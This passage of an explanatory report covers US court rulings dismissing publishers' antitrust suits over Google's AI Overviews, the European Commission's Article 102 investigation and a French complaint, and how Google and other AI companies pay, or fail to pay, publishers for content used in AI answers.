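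The publishers' separate claim that Google was monopolising online news relied on an estimate that it had 66% of the market. They had counted all visits to Google and YouTube, including those to watch old music videos, and compared them with visits to other "news sites" that included Instagram and Wikipedia. Mehta called the result "utterly fanciful". The publishers had also conceded that it was "relatively easy" to enter the online news market, which undermines any claim of a monopoly.

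### Why the exchange was not tying

The publishers changed their tying claim during the case. They first alleged that Google tied search traffic to the supply of news articles. Mehta replied that Google, if anyone, was the one buying articles in this arrangement. He reasoned that the publishers were at most making one exchange, whereas tying requires a customer to take two products. He cited a standard antitrust treatise, according to which courts have tended to see such terms as "hard bargaining".

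The publishers then said they had meant that Google tied AI Overviews to its search engine. It was too late to change the claim, but Mehta considered the new version anyway and ruled that the two are not separate products. US courts ask whether enough customers want two things separately to make selling them apart efficient. Mehta found it hard to imagine people wanting AI Overviews separately from Google Search. He reasoned that if they were a separate product, every other kind of result on the page might be one too.

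In a footnote, Mehta was more open to treating the Gemini chatbot as separate, because Google launched it to compete with ChatGPT and it doesn't appear on the results page. PPC Land suggested that the footnote might prove more consequential than the dismissal. Mehta distinguished Gemini from AI Overviews partly because an Overview "is not a chatbot". That distinction became harder to draw two months later, when Google let people everywhere go straight from an Overview into a conversation in AI Mode. A future tying claim would still face the same difficulty, because publishers don't buy a chatbot from Google either.

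Mehta also doubted that the arrangement hurt Google's rivals. An article that Google copies is still available to others, and he wrote that Bing and DuckDuckGo could acquire news "just as Google does". This is probably the weakest part of the opinion. USA Today Co. and many other publishers block unlicensed AI bots but not Googlebot. An AI company without a search engine therefore often has to pay for articles or do without them, while Google gets them free because publishers need its search traffic. The Helena plaintiffs had not argued that this put Google's rivals at a disadvantage, so Mehta did not have to address it.

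The judge also dismissed the remaining claims, including a challenge to Google's purchases of Android, YouTube and the AI company DeepMind. The most recent purchase was in 2014, and the normal limit for seeking damages is four years.

The publishers had asked Mehta for an order letting them refuse AI Overviews without dropping down the search results. They had also asked him to make Google get their consent before training AI on their articles, and to make it share its chatbot training data with rivals. A few months later, they got something close to the first request from Britain's competition regulator, whose June ruling led Google to offer its AI opt-out.

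### The Chegg and Penske ruling

Chegg sued in February 2025 and Penske in September. Both argued reciprocal dealing as well as tying, which avoided the main weakness in the Helena tying claim. PPC Land's *Penske Media says Google's forced choice broke longstanding web bargain* describes a 56-page brief, filed on 12 February 2026, in which Penske argued that Google had broken an old bargain to exchange content for visits. Penske also argued tying and said that Google was illegally maintaining its search monopoly. The Helena ruling came five weeks later, so Penske couldn't adapt the brief to Mehta's reasoning.

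Google made two main arguments. It argued that neither company had alleged the agreement such a claim requires, according to Whitford (2025), *Penske Media fails to show reciprocal dealing in US AI search case*. It also argued that it was lawfully refusing to deal on Penske's preferred terms, according to Law360's *PENSKE MEDIA CORPORATION et al v. GOOGLE LLC et al*. American courts rarely force a company to do business on terms it doesn't want, even if the company has a monopoly.

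Jason Kint of Digital Content Next attended a hearing before the ruling. According to Search Engine Journal, he tweeted that Google's lawyers called AI Overviews a "product improvement" and the exchange of content for traffic a "vague historical course of dealing". Kint thought Mehta didn't seem receptive.

Mehta nevertheless dismissed both suits on 30 September, writing that the claims "fail to get out of the starting gate" (Abu-Fadel, 2026, *Judge dismisses Chegg, Penske antitrust suits over Google AI Overviews*). He found that the companies had shown no agreement with Google, only an expectation that it would send them visitors if they made their content available for free, which he described as "simply how a general search engine works".

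Mehta's reading can be disputed, but it seems the more natural one. A publisher that knows how Google uses pages and still admits Googlebot could be said to accept Google's terms, just as a driver who parks in a garage accepts the posted prices without signing anything. But a garage at least provides a parking space, while Google fetches pages from any site that doesn't refuse and promises nothing in return, not even to list them. Mehta's reading does leave publishers in an odd position, because the less Google promises, the harder it is for them to sue over what it takes.

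*グーグルのAI Overviews訴訟、米連邦地裁がCheggとPenske Mediaの請求を却下* (久遠, 2026) reports that Mehta rejected the tying claim because he again found no separate product, and the attempted monopolisation claim because the companies had defined the market too vaguely. He didn't consider their state-law claims, so they may be able to bring those in a state court.

Mehta rejected only the claims these companies made. A different plaintiff could still bring a monopolisation case, which doesn't require an agreement, if it had a well-defined market and evidence of harm to Google's competitors. Some news coverage made the ruling sound broader. Bryant (2026), in *Penske Media Lawsuit Against Google for AI Search Summaries of Articles Dismissed*, reported Mehta as saying that antitrust laws don't apply to AI Overviews of news stories.

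### What did Mehta accept about harm to publishers?

Mehta wrote that the court was not "unsympathetic to the situation publishers now find themselves in" (Rao, 2026, *Are AI Overviews killing websites?*). He acknowledged that Google repurposes their work without compensating them. But he said that antitrust law can't replace legislation on the economic harm that innovation may cause, which leaves the matter to Congress. Abu-Fadel points out that Mehta did not say Congress should act.

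He made no finding about how much traffic AI answers have taken. None of the three cases got far enough for either side to present evidence, so Google's victories don't contradict the experiments and traffic data that show a loss.

In part of the Helena opinion, Mehta summarised the publishers' allegations, which he had to treat as true. One was that Google keeps its own costs "artificially low" by republishing news without paying, while raising publishers' costs. *US judge dismisses Google monopoly claim brought by local publishers* (Tobitt, 2026) quotes Mehta as noting this, which is easy to misread as a finding.

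### Appeals and other lawsuits

All three dismissals could go to the federal appeals court in Washington. The losing side in a federal civil case normally has 30 days to file a notice of appeal, so the deadlines would have been in April for the Helena plaintiffs and at the end of October for Chegg and Penske. There appear to be no reports that Chegg or Penske appealed. Coverage of their defeat in October also treated the Helena case as a loss and didn't mention an appeal. An appeal may have gone unnoticed, since filing one takes only a short form.

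None of the rulings decided whether AI answers infringe copyright. Copyright claims look somewhat more promising for publishers, because they don't require publishers to define a market or prove an agreement. According to Abu-Fadel, a federal appeals court recently upheld Thomson Reuters' win against Ross Intelligence, which had used material from Thomson Reuters' legal database, Westlaw, to train a competing AI product. The case is only a partial guide to claims against Google, because Google uses articles to write answers as well as to train models, and publishers allow it to crawl their sites.

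Publishers have also done better against Google over its advertising technology, where they are clearly its customers. In *In Re Google Digital Advertising Antitrust Litigation* (2025), plaintiffs including the Daily Mail and Gannett, now USA Today Co., asked a federal judge in New York to hold Google to findings from the US government's case against it. The judge partly granted the request.

### What the European Commission is investigating

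The Commission suspects that Google has abused its dominant position in search. It is examining whether Google imposes unfair terms on publishers by using their pages for AI Overviews and AI Mode without appropriate payment, and by letting them refuse only if they give up their place in Search. It is also looking at Google's use of YouTube videos to train AI.

The investigation also concerns rival AI developers, who may be at a disadvantage if Google has privileged access to this material. Mehta said this kind of harm was missing from the Helena complaint. Publishers' blocks on other companies' AI bots are useful evidence of such harm.

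Google weakened part of the case in June 2026 when it announced its AI opt-out. If publishers can now refuse AI answers without losing much, it is harder to argue that Google is forcing them to take part. In July the Commission sent publishers a questionnaire, with answers due on 28 August. *Brussels is asking publishers whether Google's AI opt-out is any use* (Stanciuc, 2026), citing Reuters, reports that the Commission asked whether they planned to use the opt-out, what would persuade them to, and what they thought of Google's decision in May to combine AI Overviews and AI Mode.

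The timing limits what the answers can show. Google was still releasing the opt-out worldwide when the deadline passed, so many European publishers must have been judging a setting they had never tried. They also had no click data yet. Publishers who want the Commission to act also have a reason to call the opt-out useless. The Commission would learn more by asking the same questions again in a few months.

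If few publishers used the opt-out, the reason would be unclear. They may stay in AI answers because they value the visits, or only because they fear losing out to rivals. The Commission would have to decide whether a choice made under that pressure is a real one.

### The French complaint

Google launched AI Overviews and AI Mode in France on 22 July 2026, more than two years after AI Overviews became available across the United States. Five French organisations announced a complaint to the Commission in a statement dated 29 October. They represent magazines, specialist publications, independent news sites, other online publishers and digital marketing businesses. Rijo (2026), in *Google faces EU complaint from five French publisher groups over AI Overviews*, reports that the magazine group has 80 member companies, with 500 print titles and 220 online ones.

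The groups say publishers depend heavily on Google to reach readers, and Google uses their work "without any transparency or effective control" in features likely to replace visits to their sites. They call themselves the largest coalition of French website publishers ever to take part in a case before the European competition authority.

The strength of the complaint is hard to judge because the groups haven't published it. Rijo notes that their statement contains no traffic figures, names no affected sites and cites no specific article of the EU treaties. The groups say they are giving the Commission documents collected since the launch, along with an analysis of Google's practices.

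France could provide unusually good evidence because AI answers arrived there on a known date, 22 July, long after they had reached many other countries. The Commission could compare how visits from Google changed after that date at French sites and at sites in places where little changed that month. It would need to allow for the August holidays, when many French people read less news, perhaps by using the same weeks of earlier years. Publishers in countries where AI answers spread gradually can't make as clear a comparison.

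The complaint also suggests that the opt-out has not satisfied publishers. The French groups were still complaining about a lack of effective control two months after the opt-out began reaching site owners worldwide.

### How EU law differs from US law

The publishers' main complaint is that Google's terms are unfair, but unfair terms alone usually don't violate US antitrust law. A company with a lawful monopoly may charge high prices or demand terms that favor it, and it breaks that law only if it harms competition, for example by shutting out rivals.

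Under EU law, imposing unfair terms can be an offence in itself. Article 102 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union bans the abuse of a dominant position, and its first example of abuse is imposing "unfair purchase or selling prices or other unfair trading conditions". The article covers what a company does on its own, so the Commission doesn't have to show that Google and publishers had an agreement.

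The table compares the private suits that failed in Washington with the Commission's case.

| Issue | Private antitrust suit in the United States | Commission case under Article 102 |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement between Google and publishers | Needed for the reciprocal dealing claims that Mehta rejected, but not for monopolisation | Not needed |
| Google's market power | Monopoly power in a defined market, for a monopolisation claim | Dominance in a defined market |
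| Unfair terms | Generally not enough without harm to competition | Can be an abuse in themselves |
| Harm to the party bringing the case | Needed, and in the market where competition suffered | Not needed, since the Commission acts for the public |
| Possible result | Court orders and three times the damages | Fines and orders to change, but no damages |

Some of the gap comes from who brings the case. Like the Commission, the US government doesn't have to prove that it was injured itself, and it won its search case against Google. The Commission can also demand internal documents from Google during its investigation, while the American publishers had to describe a convincing violation before they could see any.

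The Commission should find dominance easiest to prove. It found Google dominant in search in 2017, when it ruled that the company had favoured its own shopping service, and the EU's highest court upheld that decision in 2024. Unfairness will be harder. Google can argue that publishers get visits in return, that AI answers make search better for users, and that anyone who dislikes the terms can now opt out. The Commission has brought far fewer cases over unfair terms than over the exclusion of rivals, so it has less precedent. That may be why it is also investigating the effect on rival AI developers.

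### What could the Commission do, and when?

The Commission can fine a company up to 10% of its worldwide annual revenue. Alphabet, Google's parent, took in just over $400 billion in 2025, so the maximum would be around $40 billion. A fine near that size is unlikely. The largest fine the Commission has imposed on Google was €4.34 billion, in 2018, over its Android phone software.

A change in Google's conduct would probably matter more to publishers than a fine, because fines go into the EU budget. The Commission could order Google to stop using articles on unfair terms, or it could accept promises from Google and make them binding without ruling that the company broke the law. Google might well prefer to make promises, because it has already offered worldwide the opt-out that Britain required, and extending the rest of the British rules to the EU would be a relatively small concession. But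 those rules don't make Google pay publishers.

The case is still at the investigation stage. There were no reports by early December that the Commission had sent Google a statement of objections, the formal list of charges that comes before a finding of abuse. The investigation has no legal deadline. The Commission's Google Shopping investigation took nearly seven years from its opening in 2010 to the decision.

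Compensation would take even longer. After a finding of abuse, publishers could sue in national courts without proving again that Google broke the law, but they would have to prove how much they lost. In November 2025, more than eight years after the shopping decision, a Berlin court ordered Google to pay about €465 million to the price-comparison site Idealo. Google could still appeal.

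## Who pays publishers for the content that AI answers use?

Most publishers get nothing when Google uses their articles in an AI answer. Google has about 400 publishers in a licensing pilot and pays roughly 100 in a separate test. It has also reportedly paid Reddit $60 million a year since 2024. Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI buy content from large news companies, but Mike Reed of USA Today Co. says such deals have slowed.

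Publishers threatening to block Google's crawler probably mainly want to be paid, since Reed and Neil Vogel of People Inc. both want a deal with Google. Google has little reason to pay for articles it can already use for free, and blocking its crawler would give it a reason.

### What a licence can cover

AI companies buy articles to train models, to use in answers, or as a live feed.

To train a model, an AI company copies a large body of text, often a publisher's whole archive. Reed told investors that an archive can be used for training only once and that real-time content would become more valuable, according to Digiday's *USA Today Co.’s AI licensing deals drive ‘notable’ revenue in Q1*. His company is still digitising old newspapers that AI companies haven't been able to train on, so it has more to sell, but only a limited amount.

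A licence for use in answers lets an AI company retrieve an article when somebody asks a question, then summarise or quote it. People keep asking questions, so the publisher can charge yearly or per use.

A live feed sends the buyer articles as soon as they are published, so the buyer doesn't have to crawl the site, and it can include paywalled articles. It is most useful for events too recent to be in a model's training data. Anthropic's first licensing deal, with the Associated Press, is for election coverage, according to an Adweek headline listed by the Japanese newsletter writer アヨハタ in *RedditのGoogle契約は、売るほど自分の首を絞める構造だった* (2026).

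Google needs deals with publishers less than its rivals do, because Googlebot already fetches most news articles. A deal could still give Google paywalled articles, a faster feed, or a promise that the publisher won't opt out.

### Google's News AI pilot

Google has avoided the large lump-sum deals that OpenAI and others have signed with major news publishers. Its main licensing programme is the News AI pilot. In July 2026, PPC Land reported that Google was paying more than 200 publishers to access their content for AI use. By late October, Google said the pilot included about 400 publishers, among them The Washington Post, CNN, Axios and the Financial Times, according to Abu-Fadel.

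The pilot seems to have grown out of deals that Google announced in December 2025 with publishers such as Der Spiegel, El País and The Guardian. Google said then that it would test AI-written article summaries and audio briefings with them in Google News. Google doesn't appear to have published what it pays.

Publishers may have to stay in AI Overviews to be paid under Google's pilot deals. Google reportedly threatened to exclude those that opted out, according to Tobitt (2026) in *'Travesty' if publishers don't take up chance to opt out*, which links to a New York Post report of 26 June. The report came about three weeks after the CMA ordered Google to offer the opt-out. The CMA's rule may allow this condition, because it lets Google negotiate a deal over whether a publisher opts out.

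If Google applies the condition, a member that opts out loses its fee as well as its clicks from AI answers. A publisher that never meant to opt out gives up nothing by signing, but one that hoped to use the opt-out to bargain for more money couldn't do so while the deal lasts.

The pilot also makes it harder for publishers to pressure Google together. Members that agree to stay in AI answers can't join a withdrawal, and Google can still use their content if other publishers withdraw.

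### Payments for contributing to an answer

Google's other programme, the "AI contribution pilot", pays publishers when their content "significantly" contributes to a reply in Gemini, AI Overviews or AI Mode, according to *Google rolls out pay-per-value AI licensing program to publishers* (Davies and Guaglione, 2026). Publishers that join get a new Search Console panel showing their monthly earnings, but not how Google calculated them. Google confirmed the programme and described it as an early-stage pilot for learning how best to reward high-quality content.

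Google is paying about 100 digital publishers for AI Overviews, according to The Information's *Google Is Paying About 100 Digital Publishers for AI Overviews*. Slashdot's summary of that report, *Google Reportedly Tests Paying Publishers For AI Search Results* (2026), says one publisher earned more than $1 million over a year and another received roughly $50,000 to $60,000. The gap may only mean that one publisher is much bigger than the other. But Abu-Fadel (2026), in *Google tests AI payments to publishers, but payouts vary widely*, reports that participants find the payments unpredictable and say Search Console makes them hard to track from month to month.

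These sums are small for Google. Even if all 100 publishers earned $1 million a year, the total would be $100 million, or about 0.025% of its parent company's annual revenue. For a large publisher, $1 million would also be much less than the cost of leaving, which was $4.2 million a year for the invented news site.

How much a publisher earns depends on how Google defines a contribution. Suppose an answer about a football club uses ten reports of the same match and one newspaper's exclusive on the manager's contract. If Google pays for the amount of information each page supplied, all eleven publishers earn something. If it pays for how much worse the answer would be without each page, the ten match reports earn almost nothing, because the other nine could replace any one of them. Davies and Guaglione report that payments depend more on value than on raw usage, which sounds closer to the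 second method.

Critics told Digiday that the pilot looked like a "legal fig leaf". It could help Google in the European Commission's investigation, but it could also hurt Google's case, because it shows that Google can put a price on an article's contribution to an answer. If Google can do that for 100 publishers, it would have trouble arguing that paying the rest is impractical.

| | News AI pilot | AI contribution pilot |
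|---|---|---|
| Publishers | More than 200 in July 2026, about 400 by October | About 100 |
| Who takes part | Includes large news companies | More appealing to small and mid-sized sites, and not only news |
| What Google pays for | Access to content for AI use | Contributions to replies in Gemini, AI Overviews and AI Mode |
| Reported payments | None | From about $50,000 to more than $1 million |
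| Conditions | Reportedly no opting out of AI Overviews | Publishers can leave the pilot at any time |

### Reddit's contract with Google

Reddit signed licensing deals worth a total of $203 million in January 2024, according to Fortune (2024). It stated in its stock-market filing the next month that the terms ran for two to three years. If Google's contract is one of these and lasts three years, it ends around January 2027, which fits the July 2026 reports that it was ending soon.

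The contract let Google train its models on Reddit posts and show the posts in its products. It also gave Google a direct, structured feed of new posts and gave Reddit access to Google's AI tools for developers. When Google announced the deal, it said the deal would not change how it used public pages it could already crawl. So Google seems to have been paying for speed and convenience more than for permission. The deal became more valuable once Reddit blocked other search engines.

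Google's fee is now a small part of Reddit's revenue. Reddit took in $895 million in the third quarter of 2026, including $48 million from sources other than advertising (Rijo, 2026, *Reddit ad revenue gains 54% to $847m as daily users stall*). At $60 million a year, the fee is $15 million a quarter, or 1.7% of the total.

Visitors from Google may be worth more to Reddit than the fee. Reddit says people who log in or use its app account for more than 80% of what it earns from its audience. Other visitors therefore brought in up to about $170 million in advertising revenue in the quarter, and many of them must come from search. Losing a tenth of that revenue could cost Reddit more than the fee.

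Reddit's search referrals fell by more than one million a week on average in October, according to EconoTimes' *Reddit Revenue Rises 53% as Search Referrals Fall Further* (2026). Chief executive Steve Huffman said "the AI mode does not drive traffic." His leading explanation for the fall was AI Overviews and AI Mode, though he also mentioned lower rankings for machine-translated pages.

Google pays Reddit $60 million a year for its posts and can use them to write answers that replace visits to Reddit. This partly supports the title of アヨハタ's newsletter, which translates roughly as "Reddit's Google contract was built so that the more it sold, the more it strangled itself". But refusing the contract wouldn't have prevented the problem, since publishers with no contract are losing visits in the same way without being paid.

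By July 2026, Reddit and Google were discussing a renewal of their deal. Bloomberg had reported in September 2025 that Reddit wanted the next deal to include more traffic from Google and a price that could rise as its posts became more important to AI answers. When an analyst asked on the first-quarter call in 2026 whether the fee reflected what Reddit's data was worth, Huffman declined to discuss specific deals. On 30 July, he wrote to investors, "People don’t want a summary of Reddit; they want Reddit." Reddit's shares opened about 16% lower after it reported results, according to eMarketer's *Reddit posts 64% ad revenue jump, but Google dispute clouds outlook*.

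Search consultant Glenn Gabe pointed out in July that Reddit's trouble in Google's rankings coincided with the renewal talks. The timing isn't evidence that Google used rankings to pressure Reddit, since many sites without contracts lost traffic over the same months. But Reddit is in an awkward position, because the company it wants more money from also controls much of its traffic.

In October, Reddit said it would test a login-only version of its site in one or more countries outside the United States before the end of the year. One purpose is to keep AI companies from scraping its posts, according to *Reddit Is Going Login Only. Blame Google* (Vargas, 2026). A login-only site could strengthen Reddit's bargaining position. If Reddit extended the test worldwide, Google could no longer crawl the posts as public pages, and a contract might be its only way to get them. Reddit warns that it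 could also lose users and advertising because of the change.

By early December, no one had reported whether Reddit and Google had renewed the contract or let it lapse. Reddit's non-advertising income was still growing in the third quarter, so Google was probably still paying.

### What other buyers pay

Some of Google's rivals have paid publishers much more than Google is known to pay through its pilots. News Corp's 2024 deal with OpenAI could be worth more than $250 million over five years, according to the Wall Street Journal, which News Corp owns. The Journal also reported that Amazon had agreed to pay The New York Times $20 million to $25 million a year. Deals of this size have gone to a few very large publishers.

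USA Today Co. has agreements with Meta, Microsoft and Perplexity, an AI search company. It reports the income as part of "digital other" revenue, which also includes syndication, affiliate commissions and other licensing. That revenue was $33.8 million, $20.4 million and $21.3 million in the first three quarters of 2026, so the company earned less than these amounts from AI.

The yearly changes give a better idea of what the AI deals bring in. First-quarter revenue in this category rose by $18.8 million from a year earlier, according to PPC Land (2026). Third-quarter revenue rose by 24.8%, or about $4.2 million. If the rest of the category stayed level, the increase from AI deals was over 75% smaller in the third quarter than in the first. A one-off payment for archives could explain this, though the company hasn't broken the figures down.

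Reed warned investors in April that AI income would be "a little bit lumpy or unpredictable". In November, Trisha Gosser, the chief financial officer, said the timing of expected AI deals was one reason for the company's lower revenue forecast, according to Griffin. Reed's threat to block Google is harder to carry out because the licensing income that might replace search revenue is even less predictable.

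USA Today Co. treats blocking unlicensed bots as part of its licensing business. Reed plans to win more deals by blocking those bots, publishing unique work every day and digitising the archive.

### Paying per crawl or per answer

An AI company can pay a publisher each time it uses an article, instead of paying a yearly fee. Cloudflare started testing a system for this, called pay per crawl, in July 2025. The site sets a price, and a crawler that requests a page without paying gets the price and error code 402 ("payment required"). If the crawler's owner agrees to pay, Cloudflare delivers the page and collects the money.

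In July 2026, Cloudflare moved away from this model towards paying publishers when their content contributes to an answer, PPC Land reports. Suppose a crawler fetches an article ten times at one cent per fetch. The publisher earns ten cents, however many answers use the article. At a hundredth of a cent per answer, the publisher would earn nothing if no answers used the article and $10 if 100,000 did.

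Payment per answer is fairer to publishers of popular articles than payment per crawl, but it is harder to check. Cloudflare can count crawls because the requests pass through its network, but it has to rely on an AI company's own records to know which pages the company's model used to write an answer. Publishers in Google's contribution pilot have to rely on Google's records in the same way.

Under either method, Google pays only if it agrees to. Google treats a 402 ("payment required") response like a 403 ("forbidden"), so a publisher that tried to charge Googlebot for each page would in effect be blocking it.

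Microsoft has agreed to pay publishers according to how much it uses their content. USA Today Co. said in October 2025 that it was joining Microsoft's Publisher Content Marketplace, where publishers offer articles to AI products. People Inc. joined too, and Vogel compared the arrangement to ordering à la carte and the company's older deal with OpenAI to an all-you-can-eat buffet. An all-you-can-eat deal gives a publisher predictable income, while payment by use brings in more if AI products use its articles heavily and very little if they don't.

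### Advertisements written for bots

Time shows AI crawlers ads that human readers never see. These ads could earn it money even when the companies that run the crawlers don't pay. Bots account for more than half of all web traffic, according to a Cloudflare figure that PPC Land cites, so they should load the ads often.

The advertiser benefits only if a person later reads the message in an AI answer, and Time can't count how often that happens. An advertiser could ask several chatbots the same questions before and after a campaign and look for its claims in the replies, but it would need to ask many times because the replies vary so much.

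Time's ads might also break Google Search's spam policies, depending on how Time presents them. The policies forbid text that visitors can't easily see and that a site adds to manipulate search engines. An AI answer might mislead readers, too, by repeating an advertiser's claim as if Time's journalists had reported it. That could damage the reputation for accuracy that makes Time's articles worth licensing.

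### Which publishers are left out?

Most news sites have no deal with Google. Google's test without European news involved more than 13,000 sites, while the News AI pilot has 400 publishers. Some of those publishers own many sites, but the pilot can still cover only a small part of the world's news.

Small publishers most need payment for their content because they have lost the largest share of their search traffic. They also have the least bargaining power, and few have lawyers who negotiate licences.

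The contribution pilot could suit small publishers better than a large contract, because it needs little negotiation. A payment of $50,000 might cover a local reporter's salary. But Google has been approaching publishers itself, so a small site may be unable to join. Payment by contribution could also earn a local paper little money. Its articles should be valuable in any answer that uses them, because it may be the only source on its town council, but few people outside the town will ever ask about the council.

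Marketplaces such as Microsoft's could help small publishers by letting them sell content on standard terms. A copyright society could also bargain for hundreds of them together. Germany's VG Media tried to bargain with Google over snippets, but its members ended up giving Google a free licence.

Payments to publishers also don't always reach the people who wrote the material. Reddit's users supply the posts that Google pays for, but get no share of the $60 million. Freelance journalists may be in a similar position if they sold all rights to their articles before anyone thought of licensing them to AI companies.
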